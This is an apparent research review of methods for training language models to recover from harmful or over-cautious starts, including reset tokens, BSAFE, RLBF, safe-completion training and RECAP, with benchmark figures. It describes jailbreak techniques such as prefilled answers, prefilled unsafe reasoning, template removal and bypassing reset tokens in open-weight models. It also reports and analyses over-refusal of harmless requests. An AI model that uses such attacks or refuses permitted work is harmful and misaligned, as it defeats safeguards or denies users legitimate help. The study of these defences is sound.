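The W-DOOR paper is inconsistent about general ability. One passage reports that HellaSwag accuracy drops in the first epoch, then gradually recovers and passes the original model's. Another contrasts over-refusal with a "decreasing trend in general capabilities under extended training". The decline seems to have been worst for DPO, while W-DOOR lost little with more epochs. Even if the first passage is right, improvement in two measures doesn't rule out a decline in a third.

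### Three training methods compared in 2026

A broader comparison, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), found costs of that kind. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, training the model to write out its reasons before deciding whether to refuse, and ORPO, a preference method that works from pairs of answers. They didn't include DeRTa or W-DOOR and ran no tests with prefilled answers, so the results bear on the general question of whether a new objective can avoid the trade-off.

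The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, followed by the refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasons | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
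| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO beat ordinary fine-tuning on both measures for all three models, so a model that resists more attacks need not refuse more harmless prompts. This could lend some support to Zhao and colleagues. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, Gemma's d' is about 0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.7 with reasons and 2.3 with ORPO. However, ORPO needed preference pairs and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so the data may explain part of its advantage.

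Gemma trained with reasons refused almost no safe prompts, but it got only 41–43% of a 200-question MMLU sample right, compared with about 53% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also has to write its reasons before each answer, which takes time and computing power. Gemma trained with ORPO scored 45% on the MMLU sample and still refused nearly a third of XSTest prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined the models' internals for three properties they wanted. Refusal should be spread over many components, so that an attacker can't disable it by changing a few. Pushing the model towards safety shouldn't harm its general ability. Small local edits should be enough to correct mistakes such as over-refusal. No method achieved all three, and they call this a trilemma. In Llama trained with ordinary fine-tuning, pushing the internal activations towards refusal cut MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to zero.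 In Gemma trained with ORPO, pushing away from refusal across several layers reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, left MMLU accuracy unchanged and raised attack success by less than a percentage point. Adjusting a single component in the same Gemma model made over-refusal slightly worse.

"Trilemma" is probably too strong a word for a pattern in nine trained models of similar size. Nguyen and colleagues also apply their criteria loosely. They fault ORPO on the second criterion because Gemma over-refuses, but Gemma meets their own definition because it kept its general ability after safety training. They object to training with reasons mainly because it takes extra computation, which isn't one of the three criteria. Still, the comparison shows that a plot of attack success against over-refusal can leave out a lot.

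Refusal rates are noisy. In two runs of the same Gemma model with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. For comparison, the XSTest gap between W-DOOR and the original Llama is about three points.

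## Discarding a bad start instead of breaking off

A model that recovers by refusing partway through leaves the user with a partial answer and an apology. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (September 2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University proposed deleting the partial answer. They trained models to produce a special *reset token* when a draft turned harmful, and then to answer again from the beginning. (This is a different team from Zhang and Estornell's.) A false alarm might then only briefly delay the answer to a harmless request, provided that the second answer is as good as the first would have been.

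### Training a model to start again

The software around the model discards everything in the output up to and including the reset token, and sends the user the rest. The model still has the discarded draft in its context, which may help it write a safer second answer. Zhang and colleagues assumed one reset per answer, and found that answers after a reset were almost always safe.

The first stage of training is supervised, and its loss looks much like the one for ordinary recovery examples:

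−log p(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − log p(y⁺ | x)

Here x is the request, y⁺ a safe answer and y⁻ a harmful one. The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after a harmful opening, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. To choose the opening, they truncated the harmful answer at random points until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified one of the resulting openings as unsafe. This should largely avoid harmless openings, which Zhao and colleagues suspected were present in their W-DOOR data.

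After supervised training alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. The second stage therefore applies DPO to pairs of answers. The table shows the two kinds of pair that Zhang and colleagues used and a third that they mentioned but did not try.

| Purpose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage useful resets | Start of a harmful answer, reset, safe answer | The whole harmful answer |
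| Discourage needless resets | The whole safe answer | Start of the safe answer, reset, harmful answer |
| Not tried | The whole safe answer | Start of the safe answer, reset, a different safe answer |

The second kind of pair is a fairly weak lesson about needless resets, because the rejected answer has two faults. It resets for no reason and it ends harmfully. Both answers share the same opening, so DPO in effect compares the rest of the safe answer with this product:

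p(reset) × p(harmful answer | reset)

Training can shrink the product by making either the reset or the harmful text rarer, and in practice it probably does some of both. If the harmful answer has 50 tokens, lowering each token's probability by 13% cuts the product to about a thousandth, even if the reset stays as likely as before.

Both endings in the untried pair are safe, so training on it would mainly penalise the needless reset. Without such pairs, the model can learn that resetting is fine as long as something safe follows. In one of the paper's sample outputs, for example, the model refuses a request, resets, and refuses again in different words, which only wastes a little time. It would be worse if the model started a good answer to a harmless request, reset, and then refused. That refusal is also safe, so neither kind of pair penalises this directly. The user would see an ordinary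 refusal, with no sign that the model had started a useful answer.

### Safety gained, and the price of a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues trained base models on about 12,300 pairs of general conversation and 1,400 safety pairs, a ratio of roughly 90:10. They had first tried a 50:50 mix, which substantially harmed helpfulness without a meaningful gain in safety. The baselines in the table were trained on the same data but without backtracking.

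| | Llama 3 8B, baseline | Llama 3 8B, backtracking | Gemma 2 2B, baseline | Gemma 2 2B, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,033 safety prompts | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Prefill attack success | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG attack success | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| AutoDAN attack success | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.68 | 7.12 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

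The improvement against prefills is very large, and no prefill attack appeared in the training data. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate of unsafe answers as 6.1%, but the results table has 5.2%.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that backtracking does not reduce helpfulness. The MT-Bench scores are consistent with that but can't establish it. Nothing in the method should make Llama better at writing or mathematics, so its gain of 0.44 points suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance or from the choice of training settings. Gemma's loss of 0.24 points may have arisen the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't test over-refusal.

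Zhang and colleagues found that Llama reset on 49.9% of the safety prompts, although the baseline gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of them. Most resets therefore probably replaced drafts that would have been safe, and Zhang and colleagues agree that there were false alarms. On average, users would have waited about one second longer for the first word of the final answer. Since half of the prompts led to a reset, the delay in those cases was presumably about two seconds. The system also produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second because it discarded the drafts.

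These drawbacks almost disappear in ordinary use. The models virtually never reset on MT-Bench, and throughput on general conversations was unchanged, with a small delay. Neither test covers sensitive but harmless requests, where a needless reset seems most likely. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds might face a two-second wait or a refusal.

A later paper by another team, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), compares backtracking with standard reinforcement learning on a Llama 8B model that reasons before it answers. The backtracking model seemed to over-refuse slightly more. It was helpful on 75.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, against 78.0% for the other model, and on 82.0% against 82.8% of a second harmless set. It also gave fewer safe answers after a harmful prefill, at 67.5% against 79.2%, so the test didn't show the method's main benefit.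 However, the prefill was a passage of flawed reasoning, and the two models had been through different kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset token. The team was also promoting a rival method.

### Making resets rarer

Whoever serves the model can adjust how readily it resets without retraining it, by adding a constant b to the reset token's logit, the raw score a token has before the model picks one. This multiplies the odds of a reset by e^b. A negative b mostly removes resets that were uncertain. With b at −5, the odds shrink to about 1/148 of what they were, so a reset that had a 99.9% chance still has an 87% chance, but one that had a 50% chance now has less than 1%.

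With this setting, Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost speed at a similar level of safety. At −20, the model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as with no adjustment, which would be around 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%. In signal detection terms, the adjustment moves the threshold for resetting but doesn't change the model's ability to recognise harm.

An operator with expert users might want fewer resets than one with a general audience, and a provider could offer that as a setting. But the same control is a weakness in open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the reset token's probability and sees only the output the software shows. Someone running the model at home can block the token or read the discarded draft. A visible refusal in the middle of an answer doesn't depend on software to remove the draft.

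Resets could also interfere with legitimate prefills. If an operator's program supplies an opening brace as the prefill and joins it to the model's output, a reset would leave a stray brace in front of the new answer. Zhang and colleagues tested prefills only on harmful requests, where Llama reset 98.9% of the time.

### What happens when users watch the answer appear

Most chat products stream the answer, showing each word as the model writes it, so a reset has to remove text that the user has already read. The software can avoid this by holding the text back, but because a reset could come at any point, it would have to wait until the answer is finished to be sure that none of it will be discarded. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the wait for the first word of the final answer, and the software can't tell which word that is until the answer is finished.

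A compromise is to hide only the latest stretch of text. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the newest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer while a guard model checked the answer. If the guard flagged the text, the system deleted the buffer and the model rewrote that stretch, up to five times. Users waited for 57 tokens on average, 40 to fill the buffer at the start and 17 for corrections. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a translation system that holds back the first 64 characters for a similar reason. If it finds a fault later, it replaces the visible text.

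A longer buffer means a longer wait but allows a better-informed decision. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes much of the over-refusal by streaming guards to judging text before the text that follows is available. A sentence about how a poison works may look harmful until the next one names the antidote. Backtracking models have the same problem because they also have to decide whether to discard a draft before it is finished.

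### Rewriting only the bad passage

Restarting also makes little sense when the problem is one sentence in a long answer. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (March 2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model produces a backtracking token, repeats the bad passage, produces a second token, writes a replacement and continues. In one training example, a paragraph about good leaders contains "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He" to "They".

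Each safety policy can have its own backtracking token, so an operator could make corrections rarer for one subject and leave the rest unchanged. Sel and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher for whom a rule against medical information would be too strict. Separate tokens would preserve some steerability, though Sel and colleagues didn't test how well these controls work.

In a test of Gemma 2 9B on 100 prefilled answers that started well and then turned toxic, the original model continued harmfully in 52% of cases and the BSAFE model in 9%. The BSAFE paper also reports 45% for "resetting", but it describes that comparison as the method of Qi and colleagues (2024). That method ends in a visible refusal and deletes nothing, so the 45% figure is probably weak evidence about the reset token.

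Helpfulness appeared unchanged. Gemma's score on GSM8K went from 66.4% to 66.6%, and neither Gemma nor Llama 3 8B changed by more than half a point on either of two mathematics tests. However, the fine-tuning data included the training problems from both tests, which would help keep the scores up. Sel and colleagues did not test ordinary conversation or over-refusal.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same team, found a large loss of helpfulness that the mathematics scores had not shown. It compared a model trained on BSAFE-style data with a standard instruction-tuned model on LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. A judge model preferred the BSAFE model's answers only 28.2% of the time.

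They blame the training data. A language model had invented BSAFE's questions, answers and harmful passages together, and the answers were generic and rather poor. In the new version, BSAFE+, the model to be trained first writes good answers to real chat questions, and harmful passages are then inserted into them. The original answer supplies the correct continuation after each deletion. With these data, the win rate against the standard model was 49.4%. Qi and colleagues had also used the model's own answers as benign data, with little loss in AlpacaEval win rate.

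### A penalty for needless corrections

In RLBF, the follow-up's full method, the model names the type of violation and gives the number of tokens to delete, and the software removes them. The model no longer repeats the bad passage, which saves an average of 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE, or about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. A small streaming buffer can hide the change if the passage is short enough.

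After supervised training on BSAFE+ data, the model goes through reinforcement learning on its own answers. A second language model, the critic, looks for violations, and the model receives a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't backtrack, and the answer contains no violation | +1 |
| Doesn't backtrack, and the answer contains a violation | −1 |
| Backtracks from text that was harmless | −0.5 |
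| Backtracks from a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Backtracks from a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

The third row directly penalizes needless corrections, however good the new text is, which the 2024 preference pairs did not do. Let p be the chance that a passage is a violation, and suppose that every correction turns out well. Backtracking then earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − p) − p, so backtracking is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 would raise this threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 would raise it to 67%.

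But the reward doesn't penalize over-refusal. A flat refusal of a harmless question involves no violation and no backtracking, so it earns the full +1. The supervised examples, which stay in the training objective at a low weight, may limit over-refusal.

RLBF cut the success of attacks that plant harmful text in the middle of an answer from 75% to 3% on Gemma 2 9B and from 81% to 3% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. Sel and colleagues report the chat comparison only for the BSAFE+ data, so the effect of reinforcement learning on conversation is unknown. They also give no over-refusal rate. When they repeated the training with a weaker critic, which judged 82% of test cases correctly instead of about 98%, attack success rose only slightly, to between 2% and 4%. A critic that makes more mistakes might also train the model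 to delete harmless text, but they don't report how often the model did this.

Most of the protection depends on the deletions. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens, attack success on harmful LMSYS requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original model's 24%.

### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

All these methods still let the model decide what to write after the deletion, and for harmful requests that is usually a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025; not the group behind DeRTa) describes how OpenAI changed the target of safety training for GPT-5. Its *safe-completion training* judges the content of the answer, whereas earlier training judged whether the model was right to refuse the request.

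The model first learns three kinds of response from examples. It can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and a constructive alternative can get a high h even when the model doesn't do what the user asked. Suppose a bare refusal has s = 1 and h = 0.1, a full but dangerous answer has s = 0 and h = 1, and a general explanation has s = 1 and h = 0.6. Multiplying s by h gives rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

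Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, some harmless and some not. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. GPT-5 beat the older o3 by a similar margin on helpfulness, 56% to 32%, but those two models differ in many other ways.

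In automatic grading on a four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones, so people with harmless requests gained less than the overall win rate suggests. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious prompts could come from more informative refusals.

These grades also leave out every unsafe answer, which can hide a loss of helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the electrical details of firing a pyrotechnic charge. o3 gave them, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's answer more useful, but it counts as unsafe and is left out of the helpfulness average. The human comparison includes such cases, so it is better evidence. OpenAI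 had also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it previously excluded, so some of the improvement may come from the policy change.

Partial answers are also hard to score with the usual over-refusal tests. A keyword rule would count GPT-5's reply about the pyrotechnic charge as a refusal because it begins with "Sorry", and d' doesn't account for answers that partly help and partly refuse.

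Safe-completion training might suit prefilled answers well, though Yuan and colleagues did not test prefills. A model given a half-written poisoning scene could finish it and leave out the dose, instead of breaking off or starting again.

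## Training recovery from mistaken refusals as well: RECAP

Prefill-recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) also teaches it to answer helpfully after an over-cautious opening. ShengYun Peng and colleagues at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM proposed RECAP in October 2025 in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, which also compares it with backtracking. RECAP made two models much harder to attack than ordinary reinforcement learning did, without making them refuse more harmless requests. However, the team didn't compare training with and without the over-cautious openings, and their other experiments suggest that these openings may not have mattered much.

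### Prefilled reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its *reasoning trace*, before its final answer. Products often hide this trace from users. Someone who controls the whole token sequence can prefill the trace instead of the answer, and the model tends to continue in the direction the prefill sets.

Peng and colleagues tested this by prefilling models with the first 200 words of other models' reasoning. A 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests, but only 35.1% when it continued reasoning from a much smaller and less safe model. Caution carries over in the same way. The 32B model answered 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts helpfully on its own, but only 88.0% when it continued reasoning from the more cautious Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-4B continued the 32B model's reasoning instead, its rate rose from 84.0% to 93.2%,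 which eliminated more than half of its refusals.

### How RECAP trains a model

The main training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones of the kind models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests were prefilled with 500 words of reasoning toward the wrong response. (One appendix gives this share for "safety prompts" only, but another gives it for both kinds.) The mathematics problems had no prefills.

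The unsafe reasoning came from a 7B Qwen model with weak safety training. The model wrote five traces for each harmful request, and the team kept one that Llama Guard classified as unsafe or, if there was none, the one least likely to be safe. To get over-cautious reasoning, they fine-tuned the same model on safety examples until it often refused harmless requests, then collected its reasoning about the harmless training requests. They don't describe checking these traces, so some may have been less cautious than intended.

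The model being trained then continues each request 16 times, and the final answers receive rewards:

- For a harmful request, the reward is a safety score between 0 and 1 from a guard model, Granite Guardian.
- For a harmless request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct awards 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if it is unclear whether the answer complies, and 1 for a helpful answer.
- For a mathematics problem, the answer has to be correct.

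The reward ignores the reasoning. The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each reward with the others for the same request:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for continuation i, and the mean and standard deviation are over all 16 continuations. Training makes a continuation's tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in the 2024 recipe for Llama 2, the loss includes only tokens after the prefill. But that recipe trains the model to imitate a written refusal, whereas RECAP rewards any recoveries the model generates itself.

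### One harmless request under both kinds of training

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the trace begins "I should refuse answering the question as it is unsafe." A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning then refuses. The RECAP model at first continues to reason toward a refusal and plans to offer alternatives instead of instructions, but the alternatives it offers, task managers and Ctrl+C, answer the user's question.

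Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations help with this request and 12 refuse. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each helpful continuation and −0.6 for each refusal. Training then makes helping more likely, even after a cautious start. If all 16 refused, DAPO would skip the request and the model would learn nothing from it.

If one-sided recovery data includes the same harmless request at all, it appears only with an empty trace. Every flawed start belongs to a harmful request, so the right way to continue is always to refuse. A model could therefore learn to refuse whenever its reasoning looks doubtful, which might include when it has mentioned killing processes. RECAP gives no reward for that habit when the harmless request has an over-cautious start.

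The next table gives the reward, on a simplified scale, for four rules a model might learn. The last column is an extra test, because RECAP's training never prefills a helpful start to the answer for a harmless request.

| Rule | Harmful request, unsafe start | Harmless request, over-cautious start | Harmless request, helpful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue in the same direction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
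| Reverse direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge the request | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One-sided prefills cover only the first of these situations, where a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. RECAP covers the first two, so it favours judging the request over refusing everything. But a model that always reverses the prefill's direction also gets a perfect score on both, without judging the request.

An operator's prefill usually belongs in the last column. The requests without prefills offer some protection, because a model that reversed its own helpful reasoning on them would lose the reward. But the model might still treat prefilled text differently from its own. The team didn't report how a RECAP model responds to a harmless request with a helpful prefill, which would have settled this.

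### Safety, over-refusal and mathematics

The main experiments used an 8B Llama and a 14B Qwen model, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. "Ordinary RL" in the table means DAPO on the same 5,000 requests without prefills. Fortress is a set of 500 adversarial requests written by experts, and it also has a harmless subset. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| | Llama 8B, original | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Qwen 14B, original | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
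|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers: StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Fortress | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Helpful answers: XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
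| Fortress, harmless | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Mathematics: MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The gains on WildJailbreak and Fortress are perhaps the most impressive, since those tests had no prefills. We can also calculate d' and c from WildJailbreak and XSTest if we count every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal. For Llama, d' is 1.4 after ordinary RL and 2.6 after RECAP, while c stays at about 0.1. For Qwen, d' goes from 2.6 to 3.2 and c from 0.5 to 0.2. By this measure, most of the improvement came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones, although only the harmful ones are disguised.

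The evidence that RECAP reduces over-refusal is weaker. The paper reports an average relative gain in helpfulness of 7.8% over ordinary RL, but nearly all of it comes from Llama. Llama's 78.0% on XSTest after ordinary RL also looks unusually low. In the team's smaller experiment, without the mathematics problems, ordinary RL scored 90.4%. With a simpler safe-or-unsafe reward it scored 89.2%, against 95.2% for RECAP. RECAP did better in each full comparison, but the size of its lead depended a good deal on how low the baseline happened to score.

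Other groups have had mixed results. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DAPO and with their version of RECAP. RECAP raised XSTest compliance from 91.2% to 94.4% on the same Llama model but lowered it from 95.2% to 94.0% on a 7B Qwen and from 98.5% to 96.2% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B it also produced fewer safe answers on WildJailbreak, 80.2% against 82.8% for DAPO. They mention only "prefilled adversarial samples", so they may have left out the over-cautious ones. They were also promoting their own method.

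Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, tested RECAP on OR-Bench's hard subset. A Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning complied with 67.6% of these prompts before RECAP and 67.0% after it, and the 14B Qwen model went from 97.8% to 99.6%. These results are better evidence than the paper's XSTest scores, which, like those for W-DOOR, probably include the unsafe prompts. Without prefills in training, the 14B model gave safe answers to 92.7% of requests with unsafe reasoning prefilled, compared with 99.0% after full RECAP. For the 8B model, prefills in training made no real difference (99.8% without, 99.4% with).

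RECAP also lengthened the 14B model's reasoning about sensitive but harmless requests by about a quarter, from 325 to 401 tokens on XSTest and from 381 to 478 on the harmless Fortress requests. Its reasoning on GSM8K problems became shorter. For most users the extra wait would be slight, and much less of a problem than a wrong refusal.

### The share and length of the prefills

Peng and colleagues attribute the balance between safety and over-refusal to the share of requests that are prefilled and the length of the prefills. To study this, they trained the Llama model on 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, prefilling only the harmful ones and giving the harmless ones empty traces. These runs therefore test the effect of one-sided RECAP.

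| | Safe, unsafe reasoning prefilled | Safe, WildJailbreak | Helpful, XSTest | Helpful, Fortress harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefills | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| 25% of harmful requests prefilled | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| Prefills of 100 words | 93.0% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
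| 300 words | 96.8% | 79.5% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| 500 words | 98.4% | 83.7% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| 700 words | 97.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% | 87.2% |

As the share of harmful requests with a prefill rose from 25% to 100%, both helpfulness scores fell by about six points. At 100%, every harmful request had a prefill and no harmless one did, so an empty trace in training always meant that the request was harmless. A model that exploited this pattern would help whenever its trace began empty. All the helpfulness tests began that way, yet the scores fell. The model seems to have treated the unsafe prefills as its own reasoning and become more cautious in general.

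Prefills of up to 500 words reduced helpfulness only slightly, though the Fortress helpfulness score dropped by about three points between 100 and 300 words. At 700 words, both helpfulness scores were more than four points lower than at 500. The team chose a 50% share and 500-word prefills. A developer who cared more about jailbreaks might reasonably pick a 75% share, which gained 6.5 points on WildJailbreak but lost 0.8 on XSTest and 3.7 on Fortress.

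Another experiment varied the kind of reasoning in the prefills. Prefills with unsafe reasoning raised safety on WildJailbreak from 63.4% to 89.5%, while helpfulness on XSTest changed little (92.0% to 91.6%). With safe reasoning in the prefills, safety fell to 33.9%, presumably because the model could earn the reward by following text that was already right.

One-sided prefills therefore did little damage here, unlike the one-sided training that left Llama 2 refusing half of all school word problems. This is probably because half of the 2,000 requests were harmless but of a kind that models tend to refuse, and the model lost the reward whenever it refused one. Training Llama 2 on benign data matched to refusal triggers had a similar effect.

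### Whether the over-cautious prefills help

None of these runs removes only the over-cautious prefills, so their effect can only be guessed from runs that also differ in other ways. The Llama model trained with both kinds of prefill gave helpful answers to 91.9% of XSTest and 91.8% of the harmless Fortress requests, compared with 91.2% and 91.7% for the model trained with unsafe prefills alone, at the same length. These scores are close, but only the first model also trained on mathematics, and ordinary RL did much worse on XSTest when the mathematics was included. The over-cautious prefills might have prevented a similar drop, or the unsafe ones might have done it alone. Repeating the main run without the over-cautious prefills would show whether they helped.

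*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a supervised method built on the same idea, offers some indirect evidence. A teacher model inserts a mistake and its correction into existing reasoning traces. In 800 examples, the reasoning drifts towards complying with a harmful request and then returns to a refusal. Another 200 show hesitation over a harmless request, followed by recognition of the false alarm and a helpful response. Unlike RECAP, AdvChain trains the model on the whole trace, including the mistakes.

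The 7B DeepSeek model refused 16.8% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 18.0% after it. With STAR-1, a method that uses only flawless reasoning, the rate was 42.0%. Zhu and colleagues then varied the mix of training examples while keeping the total at 1,000. More hesitation examples led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, and more harmful examples led to fewer successful attacks. However, adding hesitation examples also adds harmless requests to the training data. Ordinary helpful examples might have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show how much training on correcting mistaken refusals helped.

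### From hidden reasoning to visible answers

A reversal in a hidden trace delays the user by only a few seconds. RECAP's reward also discourages breaking off a visible answer, since such an answer would probably score 0 or 0.5 on a harmless request. But the model always writes the whole visible answer itself during training, so it isn't trained on answers that someone else has begun.

The recovery may also depend on the step from reasoning to answer. Zhou and colleagues gave the RECAP-trained Qwen3-8B model harmful requests with unsafe reasoning prefilled. It answered safely 99.4% of the time, but only 57.8% of its reasoning traces contained a sentence in which it identified the harm and refused or changed course because of it. In about 29% of cases the reasoning and the answer disagreed, nearly always because unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer. They also found that, in models without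 RECAP training, internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. So the model often seems to decide again whether to comply when it begins the answer, and that point has already passed when it is halfway through a visible answer.

Peng and colleagues came closest to testing prefilled visible answers when they replaced the entire reasoning trace with unsafe reasoning and made the model answer immediately. Llama's answers were safe 98.1% of the time after RECAP and 70.3% after ordinary RL. However, they did not prefill any of the answer itself, and they did not run a matching test that paired an over-cautious trace with a harmless request.

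When RECAP models changed course in their reasoning, they often did so late. On harmful requests with prefilled reasoning, 68.9% of the first signs of reconsideration came after the first quarter of the newly generated text. Late reversals are useful against attacks, but they could also spoil answers to harmless requests. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models wrongly refused harmless requests: the reasoning could start out helpful and grow more doubtful step by step. They had selected cases that began well and ended in refusal, so their analysis doesn't show how common this is.

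A two-sided method for visible answers would need harmless requests whose answers begin with an apology and then turn helpful. It would also need half-written helpful answers that the model only has to finish, because otherwise a model that always reversed the direction of the answer's opening would again get a perfect score.

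## Training on altered chat templates and reworded prompts

A model can also lose its refusals when someone changes the text around a request, by removing the chat template or wrapping the request in a story. Template augmentation guards against the first of these changes. The evidence on its cost to helpfulness is limited to a small fall in one general score for one model and a later study's results on 300 harmless prompts. Consistency training covers rewordings of all kinds, and its costs are clearer. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stopped most of the attacks tested, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks.

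### Vicuna without its template

Jiang and colleagues tested template augmentation on Vicuna-7B, the most easily attacked of their four open models. For 60% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, they made versions with altered templates and versions with prefilled openings. They then fine-tuned Vicuna to give a predefined refusal to every version and tested it on other AdvBench requests.

The table gives attack success as measured by phrase matching. It includes two defences that do not change Vicuna's own weights. Self-Reminder adds two reminders to be responsible, and SafeDecoding uses a second, fine-tuned model to steer word choice.

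| | Template missing | Different template | Fixed opening prefilled | Tailored opening prefilled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.6% | 52.3% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 6.28 |
| Training, 5 epochs | 1.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 6.15 |
| Training, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 6.02 |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 70.4% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4% | 5.0% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 5.93 |

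By the moderator model's count, attack success without a template fell from 40.4% to 2.6% and then zero. Five epochs gave uneven protection, and the 5.1% success rate for tailored openings is probably too low, since the moderator model's count was 30.8%. After twenty epochs, the two counts nearly agreed, and almost no attacks succeeded. But training and testing used requests from the same collection and the same general kinds of attack, so Vicuna might do worse with other requests or an unfamiliar template.

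### Is a quarter of a point a significant loss?

Jiang and colleagues describe the fall in MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02 as significant degradation. They compare the first score to Llama-2-70b-chat's and say the second is below Llama-2-7b-chat's. If only a quarter of a point separates a model from one ten times its size, MT-Bench doesn't distinguish these models well.

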